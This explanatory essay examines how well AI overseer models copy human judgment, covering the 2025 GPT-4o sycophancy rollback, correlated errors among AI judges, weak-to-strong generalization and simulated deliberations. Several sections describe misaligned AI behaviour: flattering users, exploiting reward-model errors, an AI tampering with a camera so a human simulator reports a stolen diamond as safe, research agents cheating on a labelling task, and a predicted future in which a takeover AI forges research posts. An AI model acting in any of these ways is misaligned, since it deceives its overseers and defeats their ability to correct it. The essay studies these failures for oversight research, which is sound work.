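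ChatGPT had a similar problem in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April made the model flatter users, encourage their anger and support impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the influence of its main reward signal. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's pre-release tests missed the problem. Some testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company released it after users rated it well in a trial.

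In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how much of the flattery came from errors in predicting users' ratings and how much came from the ratings themselves. But the real people in the trial liked the new model, so a perfect imitation of them would have approved the update too.

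## Which departures from the human are harmless, and which human faults should not be copied?

Many differences between a model and its human overseers hardly matter, and some are improvements. For example, a model that disagreed with the people who tried the flattering ChatGPT update would have been a better overseer than they were.

Suppose a hospital replaces the pharmacist who checks its prescriptions with a model that gives a different verdict on one prescription in 1,000. The hospital can tell little about the danger from that rate alone. It also needs to know whether other copies of the model make the same errors, whether the errors serve some goal, whether they are refusals or approvals, and whether anyone can notice and undo them.

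### Four tests of an error

If the model misreads a smudged decimal point, another copy may read it correctly. But if every copy has learned from an outdated textbook that two drugs are safe together, asking more copies won't help, because they will all approve the combination. The same problem occurs in trees of imitators.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much AI judges share their errors. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, the judges provide about as much evidence as this number of independent ones:

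$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Ten judges based on five small open models had a correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their correlation was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At an error rate of 8% each, when one of them is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time.

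Choosing judges from different companies barely helped in these tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find more shared errors between models from the same developer, but also between accurate models. Even a different kind of judge may not be independent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, strong and weak models shared few errors, but weak judges are wrong more often. Adding five weak judges to six strong ones doubled the independent evidence but raised majority-vote accuracy only from 90% to 91.5%.

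Errors are also more dangerous if they serve a goal. Suppose that 100 of every million prescriptions would kill the patient. A model that errs at random on 1,000 of the million would approve only 0.1 lethal prescriptions on average. If something steers the same 1,000 errors towards the lethal prescriptions, the model can approve all 100. The goal can be the model's own or someone else's. A doctor who sells opioids could learn by trial and error which wording gets an overdose approved, just as a system in training can find a reward model's errors.

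Wrong refusals usually do less harm than wrong approvals. If a model checks prescriptions, one it wrongly refuses goes to a human pharmacist, who can approve it a few minutes later, while one it wrongly approves goes to the patient. A system that searches for approvals also can't exploit wrong refusals, although it may lose some good options. But refusing is only cautious if waiting is safe, and a patient with sepsis may die while an antibiotic is on hold.

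Finally, people can correct an error only if they can both detect and reverse it. If a skin cream is too strong, the patient gets a rash and the doctor changes the prescription. A fatal overdose is easy to detect but impossible to reverse. If a dose of blood pressure medicine is slightly too low, the doctor can easily raise it, but it may be years before anyone notices the problem.

How much harm an error does also depends on the model's job:

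| Error | Judging separate cases | Acting in a loop | Serving as a training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random refusals that a human rechecks | Harmless if waiting is safe | Harmless if waiting is safe | Loses some good options |
| Random approvals that someone notices and reverses | Mostly harmless | Harmless if someone reverses them before later decisions build on them | Dangerous, because training can find them |
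| Approvals that every copy gets wrong | As harmful as with one copy | Can recur in every run | Dangerous, and extra copies don't help |
| Irreversible approvals that serve a harmful goal | Dangerous | Dangerous | Dangerous |

### Is a less able copy safe?

Christiano hoped to build imitators that were less capable than a person but no more dangerous. This works if the imitator's weakness causes only random, correctable mistakes. But an imitator that lacks one of the person's skills must substitute some other behavior, and imitation may lead it to the wrong one.

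Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay by Christiano, gives the example of a person who teaches a robot to stack blocks. She succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and the other 5% of the time the pile collapses. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs ten seconds. It can also knock them over almost exactly as she does. The obvious choice is a robot that stacks the blocks slowly, but the usual measures of closeness don't favour it:

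| Robot's behaviour | Average agreement with the person | Total variation | KL(robot‖person) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always knocks the pile over | 5% | 0.95 | 3.0 nats |
| Knocks it over 5% of the time, otherwise stacks slowly | 0.25% | 0.95 | infinite |
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | 1 | infinite |

The person never stacks the blocks slowly, so every slow success counts against the robot. The robot that always fails scores best on two measures and ties for best on the third. KL divergence in the other order, which ordinary training reduces, can't distinguish between the robots because it is infinite for any robot that never succeeds in three seconds.

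Christiano concluded that imitation doesn't guarantee that a machine "won't do anything I wouldn't do", and that people shouldn't want such a guarantee. When a machine can't match the person, its behaviour depends on how it approximates theirs. Christiano considered rewarding the robot for results a sensible solution to the problem with the blocks, but he still wanted to fix imitation because maximising results has its own dangers.

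An overseer model could fail in the same way. Suppose a code reviewer finds most security holes by tracing how data moves through a program, but on busy days she just writes "looks good". A model that can't trace the data can still learn to write "looks good". A slightly less intelligent person would probably notice that she was lost and ask for help, but the model may never have seen the reviewer do that. A less able copy is therefore safe only if it keeps the skills that made the reviewer safe, including the ability to recognise when a case is too hard.

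### Does a safe model need human-like motives?

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a model that departs further from the human by behaving well for reasons no person would have. He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods give an AI a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn reward. They argue that the world such an AI would most like to create would be worthless to people, and that a superintelligent AI could take over and create it.

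Carlsmith thinks current methods may well produce AIs with strange drives. He also accepts that a small flaw in an AI's values could ruin the future if the AI optimised the world for those values as hard as it could. He argues that developers should instead build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to "go rogue", which includes resisting shutdown and seizing power. Such an AI needs to reject these actions whenever it has a real chance to take them, but it doesn't need to reject them in every imaginable case or have the right vision of the future.

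He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The AI will be safe if the two concepts also agree on the dangerous inputs it meets. People's concepts of honesty also differ slightly, and these differences don't make people dishonest.

Carlsmith compares this with image recognition. A classifier can recognise cats in new photographs even though its concept of a cat is strange enough that a specially altered image can fool it. A search for the most cat-like image would depend much more on the exact concept. He thinks rejecting rogue actions is more like recognising cats, because an honest person checks that an action is honest enough and then considers other things.

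Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would constantly be in situations unlike its training, because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith thinks this could happen but doesn't have to. Developers could finish making an AI more capable before giving it any dangerous options, and then test it thoroughly. They could also keep reviewing a random sample of its live decisions, much as in Christiano's counterfactual loop, so that the dangerous cases look no different from the ones they review.

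Carlsmith also admits that an AI with ambitious goals might find a route to power that its scruples don't rule out, or behave well only to pass its tests. Both problems are harder when the AI's motives are strange, because people can't easily predict what it will do. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such an AI once it is smarter than people.

His argument suggests that an overseer model needs to be exact where mistakes could be disastrous and can be looser elsewhere. Suppose the hospital's model agrees with the pharmacist on all 100 lethal prescriptions but disagrees with her on 1% of the others. It makes about ten times as many errors as the original model, but none of them is lethal. However, the hospital would need to know which kinds of prescription can kill. How exact the model must be also depends on its job. A model that judges separate cases resembles the cat classifier,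 but optimizing against a reward model is something like searching for the most cat-like image, so a reward model needs to be much more exact.

### When the human judges badly

Copying the human exactly in dangerous cases helps only if the human judges those cases well. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs that are unfamiliar or designed to fool them. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be immune. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a description of the human as "a really badly designed AI" that has passed safety tests only on a very narrow range of inputs.

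One of Dai's examples is a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient. Is it wrong to switch the game off? Does it matter whether the player saves it first, or whether identical creatures exist in another copy? There is no safe default, because keeping the game running for no good reason could waste enormous resources. Few people have instincts they can trust about these questions, so a perfect copy of a person would answer them as unreliably as the person.

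People disagree about what to trust in such cases. One commenter argued that gut instinct is the safety check, because a clever theory can persuade someone that mass murder is justified, while most people instinctively feel it's wrong. Dai replied that instincts come from narrow experience, though he later suggested that instinct and reflection should check each other. Another suggestion was to train the human overseers and use them in ways that tolerate their remaining weaknesses. Those weaknesses are harder to tolerate in an imitator, because it can answer millions of questions that nobody would have thought to ask a person.

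### The human simulator

People also judge badly when they lack information that the model has. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI's predictor forecasts what a security camera will show after a given series of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions that lead to videos they like. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, but people watching the video can't see it.

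Developers could add a "reporter" that uses the predictor's internal information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on simple cases in which people can be sure of the answer. Two quite different reporters would do well:

- The direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms and answers from that.
- The human simulator works out what a person who saw the video would believe and gives that answer.

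If the human labels are all correct, the two reporters give identical answers in training. When the AI later fools the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. Labelling errors can even make training favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 20 of 10,000 cases, the human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 9,980.

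The human simulator is the perfect overseer model by the usual measure of fidelity, since it gives exactly the judgment that the overseer would give. A useful reporter would instead give the judgment the overseer would reach if she had the predictor's information, and developers can't collect examples of that judgment in the cases where she is fooled. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict or respond more to changes inside the predictor. But a human simulator could get this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose which of the many situations that fit the video to describe.

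### Learning from a supervisor without learning her mistakes

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a strong model must copy its supervisor's errors. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. Another copy of the larger model learned from correct answers, which showed how well it could do. They measured how much of the gap the weak labels closed:

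$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and a copy of the student trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the copy. A student that imitated the supervisor perfectly would also be right 60% of the time, so it would recover none of the gap.

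On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. On the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10%. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, but students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first, then got worse as they learned to reproduce the errors. Burns and colleagues therefore rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. For the largest student and smallest supervisor, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

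Later work supports the idea that too much imitation is harmful. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) warns against training the student for too long, and *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that the student's advantage can disappear if it learns from too many of the supervisor's labels.

Another approach is to discard labels that are probably wrong. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from a supervisor's internal activity whether each of its labels was correct. One supervisor answered only 52.6% of general knowledge questions correctly, but about 98% of the labels the network selected were right. A much larger student scored 79.4% before training, 86.0% after training on randomly chosen labels, 87.1% after training on the selected ones, and 87.0% after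 training on correct labels. The method needs some correct answers to similar questions, and it works less well when the type of task changes.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, nine Claude agents spent five days looking for better methods and recovered 97% of the gap on a set of chat preferences, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had spent a week tuning earlier methods. But one of the agents' best ideas improved the result by only half a point when tried on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and that could have been chance. The agents also found ways to cheat. On a set of maths problems, for instance, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, which let them predict the labels without using the supervisor.

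These results are encouraging for factual questions but harder to apply to an overseer's values. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could tell when a student had corrected a mistake. If a student is less cautious than its overseer, nobody can look up whether it has corrected excessive caution or lost a value it should have kept. Rewarding the student for confidence in its own views would encourage both changes.

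Burns and colleagues also warn that their experiments may make the problem look too easy. A large model may have no ready-made way to imitate a small model's mistakes, but future models will probably be very good at representing human behaviour, so the human simulator may be easier for them to learn.

### Judges that share errors with the systems they judge

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that student models improved more when their supervisors' errors differed from their own. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for differences in accuracy. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a supervisor's value depends on both how many errors it makes and which of them the student inherits.

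To measure similarity, Goel and colleagues had to allow for the fact that accurate models agree often anyway. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will both be right or both be wrong on

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$$

of questions. A simple measure of similarity is how much of the remaining 18% they also agree on. If they agree on 91% of questions, the score is 9/18, or 0.5. The researchers' own measure also uses the probability each model gives to each answer and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

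In one experiment, nine AI judges marked the answers of 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84. The effect was weaker but still present after adjusting for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which did better on a multiple-choice version of the test. Across 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes. These correlations don't prove that similarity causes the higher marks.

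A judge's accuracy doesn't show whether it shares the system's mistakes. Suppose the system and the judge each get 10% of questions wrong, and the judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. If their mistakes are independent, the judge accepts wrong answers to at most 1% of all questions. If the judge shares 60% of the system's mistakes, it accepts wrong answers to 6%, even though it still gets 90% of questions right when tested alone.

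## Can a simulated deliberation stand in for a real one?

An overseer's quick answers reflect her mood and the gaps in her knowledge, and a faithful copy reproduces both. Copying the answer she would reach after long reflection might avoid this. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives the underlying theory, which holds that people who ask what is right are asking where their own way of deciding would lead if they had more knowledge, more self-understanding and more time to weigh arguments, without being manipulated by any of them. For example, a hospital with one afternoon to decide who gets its last ventilators in an epidemic could ask a model what its ethics board would have decided after a year of study.

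### A goal that nobody computes

The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines indirect normativity as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance through what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) gave what he believed was the first precise goal of this kind that would not obviously lead to terrible results.

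His definition combines a mathematical model of a particular person's brain, chosen to explain a set of brain scans, with a hypothetical computer that has unlimited power. The simulated person can use the computer for as long as they like, and could build a pleasant place to live, create a community of colleagues and work out what matters. At the end the process outputs a number, and the AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible. The simulated people can reason about the AI's behaviour and set the number accordingly.

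Nobody runs this process. The AI only has to reason about what it would produce, much as a reader can guess that the number would be low if the AI tortured people. A commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano's summary of the proposal, doubted that the AI could do this. Suppose the definition contained only a cryptographic hash of the brain scans, a short code that identifies the scans but can't practically be used to recover them. The goal would be the same, and people would still know that it ruled out torture, but the AI could not work this out from the definition. Christiano had suggested that an AI could borrow people's understanding of one another by asking them, but the commenter doubted that it would know what to ask.

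Others worried that the simulated person, given unlimited computing power, might put the work off forever in favour of simulated pleasures, and that early choices about their surroundings might change their later ones. Christiano accepted that values could shift. Anyone who found themselves with an infinitely powerful computer would realise that they were hypothetical, and he expected this to change his own view of how much hypothetical people matter. He did not consider the proposal an adequate solution, and wrote that nobody would want to run an AI with these values.

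### Simulated researchers

A less ambitious plan is to have a model imitate AI alignment researchers and use the research it produces. John Wentworth called this the best of the "Dumb Alignment Ideas", because imitated researchers should do no worse than the real ones and could work faster. But he distinguished simulating researchers in a stable environment for many years from predicting what they will write, which is what a language model does when prompted for a Wentworth post from 2050.

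A good predictor considers everything that might happen before 2050, including an AI takeover. Suppose that it gives a takeover a probability of 31 in 32, and that Wentworth publishes a post in every future without one. Even if an AI that had taken over would forge such a post only one time in ten, the chance that the predicted post is genuine is

$$\frac{1}{1+31\times 0.1}\approx 0.24$$

The forgeries would presumably try to influence their readers in ways that help the AI take over.

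A prompt can't remove this problem, because it only selects among futures to which the model already assigns some probability. The developer wants to know what researchers would write in a world where nothing threatens them, and Wentworth thinks that requires changing the model's internals. Telling the model that no takeover happened may not help. If the model assigns a one-in-a-million chance to humanity avoiding takeover, most of the futures without a takeover are strange ones, such as a nuclear war or an asteroid strike, in which nobody is doing research. He concludes that imitation helps mainly when people are already close to solving the problem, and that prompts asking for text from the near future are safer. The hospital would face a milder version of this problem if it prompted a model for next year's board minutes, since the model would also predict next year's budget cuts and lobbying.

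One commenter suggested simulating a researcher who wakes up on the same morning again and again, with a written record of all their earlier work but no memory of it. The simulation would never go far into the future, and developers could occasionally ask the real researcher, "What would you do next?"

### A conclusion with nothing to check it against

Checking individual mornings of a simulated deliberation doesn't check its conclusion. A hospital can check a model's prediction of a pharmacist's verdict on a prescription by asking her, but it would have to wait a year to check a prediction of what the ethics board would decide after a year of deliberation.

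Small errors may also send the deliberation in a different direction. Suppose that the board's year includes 100 points where it could take one of two lines of argument, and that the model picks the board's line 99% of the time. The chance that it follows the board all the way is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

This matters only if different lines of deliberation lead to different conclusions. If most lead to the same conclusion, a crude model may be good enough. If they don't, the board itself might decide differently depending on which paper it read first, and there is no single conclusion for a model to reproduce.

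A developer can test for this by running the simulation many times with small changes. Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics* compares two panels of six language model personas that chose between four rules for allocating ventilators. The second panel replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist with a Kantian and a lawyer. Both panels chose the same rule by four votes to two, but three of the four members who stayed changed their votes. The nurse, for instance, switched after the lawyer explained the legal risk of taking a ventilator away from a patient. The conclusion was less sensitive to the change in members than the reasoning was, though with only one debate per panel, chance could account for some of the changes.

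### Reflecting as people would

A simulated deliberation can also start from the right values but go wrong by extending them in an inhuman way. In a January 2026 essay, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, argues that advanced AIs will need to do "human-like philosophy", by which he means deciding how concepts apply to unfamiliar cases, such as whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. He thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend human morality to some of these cases. People may still care that an AI extends it as they would, even if they can't describe exactly how they would do so.

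Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. A superintelligent AI could influence people in ways they don't understand, so they couldn't check each case themselves. The AI would have to decide which kinds of influence count as manipulation, and people would need it to decide as they would on reflection. Carlsmith expects advanced AIs to be able to do this, but he is more worried about whether they will.

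He also gives several reasons not to exaggerate the problem. An AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to recognise that killing everyone is wrong. Many borderline cases matter little, and an AI that is unsure can often ask. Developers could therefore start with AIs that don't go rogue and use them to help with the harder philosophy. But he doubts that developers can put off dealing with manipulation, because those AIs would already be in a position to manipulate the people working with them.

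Two objections are harder to answer. People reflect differently, so someone has to choose whose way of reflecting the AI should follow. Philosophy, especially ethics, also lacks the feedback that other fields get. Forecasters eventually learn whether their predictions came true, but evidence that moral opinion has shifted does not show that the new opinion is right.

An experiment by Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, shows how a model's own views can enter when it reasons on someone's behalf. They invented 100 American voters and had models vote for them on various policies. As a delegate, the model predicted the person's vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the person would be after a yes or no vote, in one version for each of six five-year periods, and chose the option with the higher total:

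$$U(\alpha)=\sum_{t=0}^{5}\alpha^t u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the estimated welfare in period $t$, and an $\alpha$ close to 1 gives the distant future almost as much weight as the present.

On policies that divide experts, models acting as trustees with a long-term view moved towards the positions they preferred when they had no voter to represent. Agreement with those positions rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o. Across models, it rose from 19% to 62% when they represented Republican voters but fell from 92% to 86% when they represented Democrats.

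On policies with an expert consensus, trustees mostly moved towards the experts. For example, average support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. The trustees may have reasoned well, or they may have voted for what the model preferred. The experiment can't distinguish the two, because the models' own preferences matched the expert consensus on all of these policies. The voters were invented, so nobody could ask them whether they agreed.

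### How well do models simulate people?

A simulated deliberation should at least begin with the right opinions. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested this on 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours, and they also answered surveys and played games for money. The study's current version uses Claude Opus 5.5 to predict answers it has not seen from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes:

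| Method | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic details only | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Smaller model trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People often change their answers within two weeks, so researchers sometimes divide a model's accuracy by how consistently people repeat their own answers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* notes that the resulting figure was 85% when the interview study first appeared. It is now about 92% for interviews and surveys combined. But predicting the most common answer for everyone, which uses no information about any individual, scores 75% on the same measure.

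Correlation is a better measure of how well a model distinguishes between people, but it also has a ceiling. If a person's answers are a stable opinion plus random noise, and two sets of their answers correlate at $r$, then even a model that predicted the stable opinion exactly could reach a correlation of at most $\sqrt{r}$. On questions with ordered answers, people's two sets of answers correlated at 0.76, so the ceiling was about 0.87. The best prompted simulation reached 0.64, or 0.74 after Park and colleagues corrected for noise.

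The digital twins in the 2025 study of 164 outcomes did much worse, with an average correlation of 0.20. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that noisy human answers limit any twin's score, but noise is unlikely to be the main reason here. A perfect twin would score that low only if people's own repeated answers correlated at about 0.04. The twins had to predict responses to new experiments, which is closer to what a simulated deliberation requires than filling in missing survey answers. Park and colleagues also found that interviews did not help predict choices in the economic games, where the simulated people remained too rational.

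Simulated populations can be fairly accurate when researchers have survey data to train on. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a system that predicted which of two groups would favour an answer more with 84.3% accuracy, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. These questions came from families the system had seen in training. On new questions, its predicted distributions of answers were less accurate than those of Claude Opus 5.5 (a total variation distance from the real distributions of 0.047, against 0.033). Nobody can train a model in this way on the results of a deliberation that has never happened.

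### Do simulated people change their minds as real people do?

All of these tests measure opinions at a single moment. A simulation can match people's starting opinions perfectly and still mispredict how they respond to arguments.

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, tested this using America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 registered voters read balanced briefings and discussed policy with one another and with experts. The researchers gave models each voter's demographic details and had them answer the same questions before and after the briefings. Five questions measured hostility towards people in the other party on a scale from 0 to 10:

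| | Average change in hostility |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

GPT-5.1's simulated voters became more hostile while the real ones became less so, and three other models exaggerated the real change by a factor of five to seven. Wali and Tayyab think the models fell back on stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans instead of weighing the briefings. A control experiment suggests that much of the movement was not caused by arguments. When GPT-5.1 and Gemini read articles about pasta, gardening and chess instead of the briefings, hostility fell by 0.75 points in both, more than three times the real change. The comparison with the real participants is imperfect because they also talked to each other. Letting the simulated voters exchange views brought GPT-5.1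 closer to the real participants but made Gemini exaggerate the change by a factor of 18.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with a panel of South Korean citizens who considered in 2017 whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The panel answered surveys before receiving information, after studying the issue, and after a three-day discussion. The researchers built 498 agents from survey respondents' records and matched them to the panel by age, sex and initial opinion. The agents read summaries of both sides and debated in groups of six. In a control condition, each agent spoke the same number of times but saw only its own earlier remarks.

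| Support for finishing the reactors | Real panel | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|
| Before information | 57.0% | 28.7–89.0% |
| After information | 59.3% | 34.0–63.3% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 30.6–49.1% |
| After speaking without hearing others | – | 27.9–48.6% |

After the simulated debates, a majority of agents in all six models favored stopping construction, the opposite of the real panel's decision. All six models correctly reported that decision when asked directly, so ignorance of the result doesn't explain the failure. The agents reached similar positions when they couldn't hear each other, so discussion made little difference. In every model, agents were less likely to change sides when an argument came from a fellow participant than when it had no named source. When the researchers presented the same argument as the agent's own earlier statement, 81–93% changed sides.

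In a separate experiment on other Korean policies, Jang and colleagues started some groups with everyone on one side, some with everyone on the other and some evenly split. On six of seven questions, the groups ended up close together regardless of where they started, but on five of the seven, the real population's opinion fell outside the range of their final positions. So when a developer reruns a simulated deliberation and keeps getting the same conclusion, the model's own bias may be the reason.

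The reactor study has limits. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and gave each agent only five facts about its respondent. The agents exchanged just three rounds of remarks, while the panel had three days with experts and moderators. The panel's overall support barely moved during the discussion, which could mean that few people changed their minds or that many did in both directions. The released data don't show which. Agents with richer profiles and more time might do better.

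*DeliberationBench* (2026) reports that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run over 150 polls that measure opinions before and after discussion. Researchers could also use these polls to test whether a model predicts the effects of a short, organised deliberation, but not whether it predicts what people would conclude after years of reflection.

### Simulation as an aid to real deliberation

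A simulation can be useful without predicting what people would decide. In *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations*, Rountree and Gastil (2026) want simulations to support human judgment. A trainee could practise leading a simulated discussion, or a health official facing a new virus could get a draft list of disputes within minutes and show it to the communities affected. They warn that replacing human deliberation entirely would be an "anti-democratic shortcut". But they also suggest that governments short of money could use simulations in place of citizens' assemblies, which comes close to the substitution they reject. They leave tests of the simulations' realism to future research.

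*For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice* (2026) proposes something similar for everyday moral questions. A model would choose a relevant population, ask simulated members for their views, and combine the replies into an answer instead of giving its own opinion. The answer would show who was consulted and how representative they are, and users could change the population. Users could then see which population was chosen, but not whether the simulated views were accurate. In Jang and colleagues' survey tests, GPT-6-sol's personas correctly showed which of two groups favoured a policy more in only 49 of 110 comparisons.

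Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, gave simulation a more limited role at a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability. Their tool listened to the discussion and suggested what absent groups might say. Participants said the tool raised points they hadn't considered, but they found some of its suggestions too general and worried about relying on it too much.

Using a simulated deliberation to find arguments requires much less fidelity than using it to predict a conclusion, because a good argument is useful even if the person it is attributed to would never have made it. An ethics board could use a simulation to find objections to its ventilator rule, discard the weak ones and make the decision itself. The board would still need other sources of objections, because a model that selected which arguments it heard could steer its decision by leaving some out, and the board might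 not notice.

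## Can the model tell when it should ask the human instead?

If an overseer model could recognise the cases where its judgment might differ from the human's, it could hand those cases to her. It would then need to imitate her closely only in the cases it decides itself.

Suppose 1% of prescriptions are unusual, and the hospital's model disagrees with the pharmacist on 9% of those and 0.01% of the rest. Overall, it disagrees with her on about 0.1% of prescriptions. If it sent her every unusual one, about 90% of the disagreements would disappear, and she would have only 1% of her old workload. The coin in Christiano's counterfactual loop can't do this because it picks cases regardless of difficulty, so the model itself has to recognise the unusual ones.

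### Acting only where the candidates agree

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues describe an imitator that asks the human when it is uncertain. It works as follows:

1. Start with a list of possible models of the human, each with a weight that expresses how plausible it is.
2. Each time the human makes a decision, use Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the models that predicted it. The imitator's own decisions don't count as evidence.
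3. Rank the models by weight. Keep a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it. A smaller α makes the imitator more cautious, because it keeps more models (at most 1/α).
4. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it.
5. Unless the models agree, these probabilities add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, ask the human, who then chooses the action herself.

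Suppose the imitator has kept three models of the pharmacist, and they disagree about an unusual prescription:

| | Approve | Refuse | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 5% | – |
| Model B | 90% | 10% | – |
| Model C | 60% | 40% | – |
| Imitator | 60% | 5% | 35% |

If all three models gave an ordinary prescription a 97–99% chance of approval, the imitator would ask only 2% of the time.

The rule also limits $k$, the ratio between the model's probability of an action and the human's, $H(a)$. Let $m(a)$ be the lowest probability among the kept models and $\theta$ the probability of asking. If the true model of the human is among those kept, $m(a)$ can't exceed $H(a)$. Counting the decisions she makes when asked, action $a$ therefore happens with probability

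$$m(a) + \theta H(a) \;\le\; (1+\theta)\,H(a)$$

If the pharmacist behaves like model C, the prescription gets approved $0.60 + 0.35 \times 0.60 = 81\%$ of the time, 1.35 times as often as if she decided alone. The ratio can never exceed 2 for a single decision, and it approaches 1 as the imitator stops asking. Applying this limit doesn't require measuring how rarely she makes a dangerous choice.

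A treacherous model on the list can do little harm while the true model is also on it. It can only make the imitator ask the human more often, and can't raise the probability of any action the imitator takes without asking. It also loses weight whenever the human's answers contradict it.

### How strong is the guarantee?

Cohen and colleagues first prove that the imitator is unlikely ever to discard the true model. If that model starts with weight $w$, the chance that the imitator always keeps it is at least $1-\alpha/w$. For example, if $w$ is one in a million and $\alpha$ is one in a hundred million, the chance of ever discarding it is at most 1%.

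They also prove that the imitator asks less and less often. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at decision $t$ and $|A|$ is the number of possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \theta_t^3\right] \;\le\; S, \qquad S = \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

Because this sum is finite, the probability of asking can't stay above any fixed positive level forever. But the imitator may never stop asking completely. If the probability at decision $t$ were $1/\sqrt{t}$, the cubes would sum to only about 2.6, yet the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in its first million decisions.

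The last theorem concerns rare events. Suppose that some disaster would happen within $T$ decisions with probability $p$ if the human made all of them. Then the probability $q$ that it happens under the imitator, with the true model still on the list, is also small. The exact formula is long, but for extremely small $p$ the bound approaches

$$\frac{T^2 S}{\left(\ln \frac{1}{p}\right)^3}$$

This holds for every event, including those nobody has thought of. Unlike the theorems about $T^2\varepsilon$, it requires no restarts and no limit on how bad the event is.

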